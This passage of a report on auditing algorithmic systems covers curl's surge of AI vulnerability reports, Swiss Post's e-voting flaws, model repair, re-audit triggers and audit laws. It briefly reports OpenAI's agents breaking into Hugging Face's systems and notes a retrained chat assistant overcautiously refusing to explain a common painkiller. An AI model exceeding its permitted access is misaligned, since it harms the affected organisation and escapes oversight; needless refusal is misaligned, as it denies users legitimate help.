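Accurate reports turned out to be a heavier burden because maintainers can't dismiss them. By May, curl was getting four to five times as many as in 2024, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. In late October, about 10 arrived each day, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

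In November, Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes what the maintainers decided:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The wrong report described the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to remove. Nearly two weeks after the reports arrived, 11 of the bugs were still unfixed.

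Outside firms had confirmed 94% of the Anthropic findings they reviewed, while curl's maintainers accepted only 11% of these as vulnerabilities. The samples differ, since the firms focus on serious flaws and curl has already had many audits. But the maintainers are also stricter. They count a bug as a vulnerability only if someone could plausibly exploit it, and they have raised that standard as the number of reports has grown. When an audit firm advertises its success rate, a buyer should ask who judged the findings.

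A large volume of reports can be manageable if people at the sending organization review them first. The security company AISLE sent curl 29 findings in August, and 28 were valid, according to its press release (AISLE, 2026). Stenberg then asked the company for a full review, and he credits its skilled staff as well as its AI.

Since 26 October, the curl project has handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public and kept more serious ones private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg explains that the maintainers were close to their limit and wanted outsiders to help. Over 90% of past submissions fell below the threshold for privacy. Each report gets a public label that shows whether the maintainers consider it a vulnerability, and anyone can challenge their decision, as he describes in *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026). The drawback is that attackers can read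 about minor flaws before the maintainers have fixed them.

An auditor with many findings can avoid overloading the auditee by agreeing on a pace with them and starting each report with a short summary written by a human.

### Swiss Post's e-voting system

The e-voting system of Swiss Post, Switzerland's postal service, has an unusually well-documented history of publication, failure, repair and retesting, although it is not an AI system.

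In 2017 the Swiss government decided that suppliers of e-voting systems with "universal verifiability" would have to publish their source code. These systems produce mathematical proofs that let people check whether anyone has altered the votes. Swiss Post published the code for its new system in February 2019 and invited the public to attack the system from 25 February to 24 March.

Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague read the code and found a serious flaw within weeks. To keep votes secret, the system shuffles them before counting, and whoever runs the shuffle must prove that the votes are unchanged. According to the University of Melbourne's *Researchers find trapdoor in SwissVote election system*, an insider could use the flaw to change votes and still produce a proof that passed the check. The researchers thought it looked like an honest mistake by people who didn't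 fully understand the cryptography, but they couldn't rule out sabotage.

The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019) stated that the system did not meet the legal requirements and that the Chancellery would review its certification procedure. The same researchers soon found a second flaw in the proofs that could have let someone invalidate votes. Swiss Post said it would have noticed this during the count, according to Swissinfo's *Additional flaw found in Swiss Post e-voting system*.

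Meanwhile, about 3,200 people were attacking the running system. Swiss Post's *Publications and source code* reports that none of them broke in. They submitted 173 findings, of which the authorities confirmed 16, all in the lowest category. They missed the far more serious flaw that three people found by reading the code, because outsiders could not use it to break in.

Swiss Post withdrew its e-voting service that summer. In 2021 it published a new system in stages and opened a bug bounty with no end date, later offering up to €230,000 for a finding. Four cantons received licences for limited use in 2023, and the government has extended them to June 2027. Swiss Post also repeats the public intrusion test every year. Its *Results from the 2025 public intrusion test* lists 26 reports, none of which concerned the source code or the cryptography. Swiss Post accepted 16 as informative, rejected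 10 and paid one participant €500.

That participant had noticed that five invalid login attempts block a voting card, which seemed to contradict the documentation. Swiss Post replied that this was intended and promised to clarify the documentation. It published both the claim and its reply, so readers can judge for themselves.

This history is good evidence that publication can expose a flaw that official checks missed, and that an organisation can recover from the embarrassment. It also shows that repair can be slow, since four years passed between the discovery and the first licences for the new system.

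The 2025 result is weaker evidence that the code is now sound, because the test invited people to attack the infrastructure for four weeks, while people who study the code can report flaws through the standing bounty at any time. A city also should not expect this much attention for its fraud score, because national elections attract expert cryptographers and a large bounty helps. The flaw was also clear-cut, since everyone can agree that a proof should not accept altered votes. Experts can read a fraud score's code just as carefully and still disagree about whether it treats single parents fairly.

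### Repairing a trained model

A programmer can often fix a flaw in ordinary code by changing a few lines, and other programmers can see what changed. A trained model's faults usually come from many weights, so the operator may have to retrain the model. Until then, the operator can change a threshold, add a filter or switch the system off. xAI used a similar temporary fix when it told Grok in its prompt not to look up Elon Musk's opinions while the company worked on the model.

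Retraining can replace one fault with another. For example, the invented fraud model has two inputs, having moved house this year (weight 1.5) and being a single parent (weight 1.0). A single parent who has moved scores 0.62, above the cut-off of 0.5, while someone in a couple who has moved scores 0.38. If the city removes the input for single parents and retrains the model on the same cases, the weight for moving rises to 2.1, because single parents move more often. Everyone who has moved now scores 0.52, so the single parent is still investigated and the person in a couple now is too.

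Deleting the input also makes this fault harder to find, because nothing in the code refers to single parents any more. The auditor still needs to know who the single parents are to test how the model scores them, so the city should keep that information for the audit even if the model no longer uses it.

A repair can also lower the overall error rate while introducing new errors. Suppose the old model was wrong about 1,000 of 10,000 claimants and the new one is wrong about 900. If only 500 people are in both groups, the repair has helped 500 people and harmed 400 whom the old model got right. The auditor should compare the two versions case by case and check whether those 400 have something in common. Such a comparison might have alerted Amsterdam to the wider gap for full-time parents.

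The usual risk in repairing a chat assistant is overcorrection. If a developer trains it to stop giving dangerous medical advice, it may also refuse to explain a common painkiller. The auditor should therefore test it with new questions, both harmless and dangerous.

Changing the model does not help the people it has already harmed, so the city should also find the claimants whom the faulty score flagged, tell them about the error, and review any penalties that followed. It should then check whether investigations prompted by the score have skewed the records used to train the next model.

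### When to audit again

Any update can make an audit's conclusions out of date, but a full audit after every change would cost too much. At the €72,000 per audit assumed for the levy, a city that updates its score four times a year would pay €288,000 a year. If two people could rerun the main tests in a week for €6,000, one full audit and three reruns would cost €90,000.

The contract can specify in advance how much each kind of change requires:

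| What happens | What the auditor does |
|---|---|
| The operator changes a threshold, prompt or setting | Reruns the main tests on the new setting |
| The operator retrains or replaces the model | Repeats every behaviour test, with some new cases |
| A data source or a question on the form changes | Checks the new data and retests the groups it affects |
| The system is used on new people or for a new purpose | Agrees a new scope and does a full audit |
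| Caseworkers get a new procedure or much less time | Studies again how they use the score |
| Live results leave an agreed range | Looks for the cause, then repeats the relevant tests |
| Someone reports a serious fault | Tests for it, and asks why the last audit missed it |
| A year passes without any of these | Does a full audit anyway |

The agreed range needs to allow for chance. Suppose the score flagged 8% of claimants during the audit, and the office handles 2,000 claims a month. The standard error is √(0.08 × 0.92 / 2,000), or about 0.6 percentage points. If the trigger is three standard errors, the auditor returns when the monthly share falls below 6.2% or rises above 9.8%. Chance alone would cause that about once in 30 years, although seasonal changes in who applies could do it more often. The office should monitor each group separately too, since a rise for single parents could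 cancel out a fall for couples.

An operator has a reason to describe every change as minor, so it shouldn't decide alone which row applies. The audit certificate can list the fingerprints of the code, weights, prompts and settings, and lapse automatically when the running system no longer matches them. The auditor then reruns the required tests and issues a new certificate.

This would be unworkable for a feed whose operator adjusts it several times a day. The auditor could instead approve a range, such as 4 to 6 for the multiplier on replies, after testing both ends and several values in between. The operator could then change that multiplier within the range without a new test. If the operator wanted to vary several multipliers at once, the auditor would have to test combinations of them, because two changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together.

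Urgent security repairs shouldn't wait for the auditor. The operator can install them immediately, record the new fingerprint, and have the main tests rerun within a week.

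## What the law requires and what compulsory audits have delivered

The city in the specimen scope commissioned its audit voluntarily, but the law requires some organisations to commission one. The table shows the main rules as of early December 2026, along with the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September.

| Rule | Who it covers | Who checks, and who pays | Access | What becomes public |
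|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | An outside firm, every year. The platform chooses and pays it | All relevant data and premises, including algorithms | The audit report, minus confidential parts, and the platform's reply |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from 2 December 2027) | Providers of systems for hiring, credit, benefits, policing and similar uses | Usually the provider itself, at its own expense | Regulators can demand documents and data, and source code as a last resort | An entry in an EU database, for most systems |
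| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion | An independent auditor, every year. The employer or the tool's vendor pays | None guaranteed | A summary of the results |
| Illinois's SB 315 (audits from 1 January 2028) | Large developers of frontier models | An independent auditor, every year, whom the developer hires | The Act sets rules on access | A summary and a redacted report |
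| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | An external auditor whom each company hires | Not specified | Not specified |

The first three rules apply to systems that already shape people's decisions, while the last two apply only to frontier AI companies and focus on severe risks. An auditor in Illinois might examine how OpenAI keeps its models from assisting a cyberattack without testing whether ChatGPT gives good medical advice.

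In Europe, the AI Act probably covers a welfare office's fraud score, but it normally lets the provider do the assessment. In the United States, none of the rules in the table applies to such a score.

### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The European Commission has designated 28 services as large enough to require these audits, according to *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act* (Erkul Dayanc, 2026). It added ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, as a search engine, because ChatGPT can search the web to answer questions. ChatGPT's extra duties start at the end of December. Under the rule that Eurlexa reproduces, the first audit covers the period from that date, and the auditor has a year from then to finish the report. ChatGPT's first report is therefore due by the end of 2027.

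Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* gives the text of Article 37, which sets the conditions for auditors. A firm can't audit a platform if it sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and it must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result. These rules are sensible, but auditors of Gujarat's factories still invented readings under a stricter three-year limit.

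For each obligation, the auditor's conclusion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the overall opinion isn't "positive", the platform has a month to adopt a plan for following the auditor's recommendations, and it must later publish that plan. It may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes any alternative measures it has taken.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets detailed rules for the audits. Auditors can ask for access to algorithms, test environments and staff at any time. They need a "reasonable level of assurance", meaning high but not absolute confidence in their conclusions. The regulation sets no common criteria, so each auditor has to define its own, based on the benchmarks that the platform itself uses to monitor its compliance. According to Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026), large audit firms objected to defining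 their own criteria during the consultation because results would be hard to compare and auditors might lose some independence.

Article 40 separately lets researchers apply for a platform's internal data to study risks such as the spread of illegal content. A national regulator checks that they are independent of commercial interests and can protect the data, then sends the request to the platform. Platforms must also let qualifying researchers collect public data from their sites. An auditor can usually see more than a researcher, but the researcher chooses the question and doesn't work for the platform.

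### What the audits found

The first 19 audit reports came out in late 2024. They exposed errors that nobody outside the companies could have found. Zalando's auditor applied the online shop's own methods to its internal data and got different numbers from those in its transparency report. Booking.com had published the wrong number of government orders about illegal or unsafe products. LinkedIn had no inventory of the systems that produced its figures, so its auditor couldn't verify the figures. Platforms had been publishing transparency reports voluntarily since 2010, but Zornetta points out that outsiders had never been able to check them.

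The reports also revealed how platforms interpret vague legal terms. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, notes that Facebook takes "without undue delay" to mean within 72 hours when it handles complaints. The law also requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook starts doing this at seven violations in a year, with a 24-hour block.

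The overall opinions are much less informative, because a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. If a platform has 80 obligations and an independent 6% chance of failing each one, the chance that it fails at least one is more than 99%. In the second round, 19 of 23 services got a negative overall opinion, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

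Conclusions on individual obligations seem to be improving. KPMG, which audits some of these platforms, found that the share of negative conclusions fell from 11% in the first round to 6% in the second. Platforms most often failed the obligation to tell people promptly what happened to content they had reported and how to challenge the decision. Auditors gave a negative conclusion on it in 43% of reports.

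But the improvement is hard to interpret. Zornetta's table for the first round lists 39 failures in 1,195 conclusions, or about 3%, which differs from KPMG's figure for the same reports by more than the improvement itself. KPMG's percentages also leave out obligations on which auditors gave no opinion, including some of the most contested ones.

#### Skipping the hardest questions

The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the first 19 audits. Their industry group advised members that they should often withhold a conclusion on an obligation if the Commission was already investigating the platform over it. EY withheld conclusions on 14 of Facebook's obligations for this reason, including the duties to assess and reduce the service's risks to society.

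The firms argue that the Commission may have important evidence they haven't seen. Albert suspects that they also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them (*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, 2025). Holznagel finds no basis in Article 37 for giving no opinion, and thinks audits matter most where a regulator already suspects a violation. He is right that possible unseen evidence is a poor reason to give no opinion, since an auditor could explain what evidence its conclusion rests on.

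X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, didn't follow the group's advice and found that X had failed to assess properly how its content recommendations, moderation and advertising contributed to risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these points, citing the Commission's investigation, and then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the industry group. BDO gave no conclusion on the matters under investigation. Zornetta counts nine failures in FTI's report, while KPMG found no negative conclusions in BDO's. X may have fixed some of the problems, but a reader can't tell how much of the change is due to X and how much to the new auditor.

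FTI's report also shows that even a critical auditor can miss failures. After reviewing X's internal processes, FTI found that X gave researchers proper access to public data. The Commission had already accused X of failing to do so, and in December 2025 fined it €120 million, partly for that failure. FTI could have tested access better by applying for it as a researcher.

Some auditors again withheld conclusions in the third round, whose reports companies are still publishing. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that KPMG gave no assessment of how TikTok protects minors, and that Deloitte left out seven of the risks at the shopping site Shein. FTI, by contrast, rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. It also found that AliExpress hadn't shown that its measures against illegal and counterfeit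 goods worked well enough.

#### Checking paperwork instead of the feed

The audits reveal least about the algorithms that choose what people see. EY's report on YouTube says the firm gives no opinion on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in other reports. EY did compare YouTube's code and documentation with its public description of the main factors in its recommendations, and found that they matched. This check is useful, but it doesn't show how the recommendations affect viewers.

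Holznagel gives an example of what auditors miss when they don't test. Large platforms must offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. Campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram didn't save users' choice of this feed, so users had to keep selecting it. Anyone with a phone could have checked this in a few minutes, but EY didn't report it as a problem. EY had agreed with Meta not to give opinions on how to interpret the law, so it had no criterion for deciding whether offering the choice without saving it met the requirement.

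A Commission official was more positive about the first round of audits, saying that auditors had worked "diligently" and that many companies were already correcting themselves (Bertuzzi, 2024, *Facebook, TikTok, YouTube were diligently audited under EU digital rulebook, official says*). Both views could be right, because the audits have pushed companies to document their procedures and correct their figures, which accounting firms are good at checking, but have produced little evidence about whether feeds harm people.

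### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates software that scores or ranks job candidates. Since July 2023, employers have been allowed to use such a tool only if it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least 10 business days before using the tool (Langley, 2026, *NYC Local Law 144*).

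The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group that the tool selects most often. If the tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish 0.75 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The ratio doesn't show whether the tool picks good employees, or whether it makes more mistakes about women than about men.

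Few employers publish audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 reports and 13 notices. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgment or substantially assist it. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet that test, and outsiders usually can't check.

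The city hasn't done much better at finding violations. The state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Among 32 companies, the city's consumer and worker protection department found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found 17 possible cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

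Penalties run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and every day of use counts separately. An employer that uses an unaudited tool for 200 days could owe $299,000. But if the city notices 6% of violations at the companies it reviews, roughly its record so far, the expected penalty for a company under review is about $18,000. If the city reviews only one employer in ten, an employer's expected penalty falls to $1,800, probably less than an audit costs. Better detection would therefore do more than higher fines to make employers comply.

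### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates a system according to its use. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, as well as decisions by public authorities to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. Providers must test these systems, manage their risks and keep technical documentation. Before selling one, they must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets these requirements.

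For most high-risk uses the provider does this check itself, so it isn't an independent audit. Some biometric systems must be checked by an outside body, which the provider pays. Regulators can inspect the documentation and training data. They can also demand source code, but only if they need it to assess the system and other methods have proved insufficient. The provider doesn't have to publish the code.

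These duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The new dates are fixed, even if the technical standards companies are waiting for arrive late.

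Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) cites a former negotiator of the Act who said that a hiring system sold before the deadline might stay outside the law indefinitely. The exemption gives companies a reason to sell early and then avoid major improvements. Systems for public authorities must comply in 2030 regardless of age, so a city that buys a fraud-scoring system in 2027 may have more than two years before the rules apply. Before then, the city can write the same requirements into its contract with the supplier.

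The Act exempts open-source developers from some requirements, but not for high-risk uses. A fraud score has to meet the same requirements whether or not its code is public. Developers who release general-purpose models under an open licence can skip some of the technical documentation if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Models the Act classes as a systemic risk, generally the most capable ones, don't get the exemption.

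### Illinois and the White House Accord

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Similar laws in California and New York don't require them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer becomes large enough to qualify, whichever is later. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer. According to Carahsoft, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the state, which can impose fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

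The auditor checks whether the company follows the safety framework that the law requires it to write and publish. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes some of the required contents, such as how the company protects unreleased model weights from theft. A company that promises little will pass the audit more easily than one that promises a lot. The Digital Services Act has the same weakness, because platforms supply the benchmarks. But because the framework is published, outsiders can object to weak promises before the audit begins.

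In the one-page White House Accord, each company promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 3 December the White House announced that the companies would hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA, 2026). The auditors may therefore start work before those standards exist.

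Neither account of the Accord covers what the auditors may see, how long they can serve or whether anyone will publish their findings. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring a friendly auditor and giving it almost no access. The terms of the auditors' contracts will be a better measure of the Accord's value than the number of auditors hired by the deadline. The companies could publish those terms without revealing any trade secrets.

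### Laws that require public code

None of the five rules requires anyone to publish source code. The Digital Services Act makes platforms describe the main factors in their recommendations, but X's code releases go well beyond that. Duties to publish code mostly apply to governments, which have fewer trade secrets to protect and whose decisions people can't avoid by choosing a competitor.

France has one of the broadest rules. Under a 2016 law, anyone can request the source code of software that a public body uses, with exceptions for matters such as security and the detection of offences. A public body that uses an algorithm to make a decision about someone must tell them it did so and, on request, explain what data it used and how it weighted the factors in their case.

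The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net used these rules to investigate the score that France's family benefits agency uses to choose whom to check. In 2023 it published the code of two versions that the agency no longer used. The score was a simple weighted formula, and the code included the weights, so the group could calculate scores for invented families. It found that a low income or unemployment raised the score. The agency refused to release the version in use, saying this would help people cheat.

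Publishing the code for a scoring system after replacing that system is a good compromise for other welfare offices too. The old code shows how the office treated people, and it is less useful to cheats as long as the new version uses different inputs. The drawback is that the public learns of an unfair rule only after the office has stopped using it.

France's university admissions system, Parcoursup, shows how a publication rule can fail to cover the most important step. The government published the code that matches students with places, but each university ranked its own applicants and could keep its method private. In 2020 the Constitutional Council ruled that universities must publish their criteria after each admissions round, including how far they used algorithms.

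Canada's federal government must release custom code it owns for automated decisions, with exceptions for sensitive cases. Since 2024, Switzerland has required federal bodies to publish the software they develop, unless security or someone else's rights prevent it. It had earlier imposed a similar duty on Swiss Post's e-voting system. New York City instead publishes a yearly list of its agencies' algorithmic tools and relies on the agencies to report them, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A list is less informative than code, but people need to know a system exists before they can ask for its code.

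### Are compulsory audits worth it?

The main argument for making audits compulsory is that companies can otherwise refuse them or set terms that suit themselves. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the only outside investigation was the one OpenAI allowed. Goyal and colleagues point out that California's law didn't require OpenAI to report the incident, because it covers only narrowly defined "critical safety incidents". Zalando and Booking.com might never have let outsiders find the errors in their figures if the law hadn't required an audit.

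Cost is a weak objection to audits of the largest companies. An audit at the second of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels costs about $1 million or more, and $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million a year. The objection is much stronger for small organisations, since the €72,000 specimen audit could cost a small town more than the fraud score. A law could base the audit requirement on the number of people a system affects, or let towns that use the same score share an audit of the model and check only their own thresholds and procedures separately.

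Box-ticking is a more serious problem, and Europe's experience suggests that it results from how legislators write the rules. Auditors who have to give firm conclusions on vague duties, without agreed criteria, are likely to prefer checking documents. Chapman (2025) observes in *From Ambiguity to Accountability* that the results then depend on which firm does the audit. A regulator could instead specify some tests, such as choosing the non-profiling feed on 100 accounts and checking a week later how many still have it.

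Auditors also risk being captured by the platforms that choose and pay them, and X has shown how easily a company can replace a critical one. The Commission could require a platform that changes auditors to explain why, and require the new auditor to follow up every negative finding in the last report. It could also tell auditors to stop skipping matters under investigation. Having someone else appoint the auditors would address the conflict of interest more directly, but it would cost far more than these changes.

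A badly enforced mandate may be worse than none if people assume someone has checked the system. A job applicant in New York could reasonably believe the law protects them from biased software, even though most employers publish nothing and the city rarely notices. But voluntary audits would also leave that applicant unprotected, since an employer with a biased tool has the least reason to commission one.

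The Commission is reviewing the Digital Services Act. It is collecting evidence until 22 January 2027 and aims to finish by November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026). The newspaper's list of review topics includes complaint handling and codes of conduct but not audits, so anyone who wants better audit rules should raise the subject before the January deadline.
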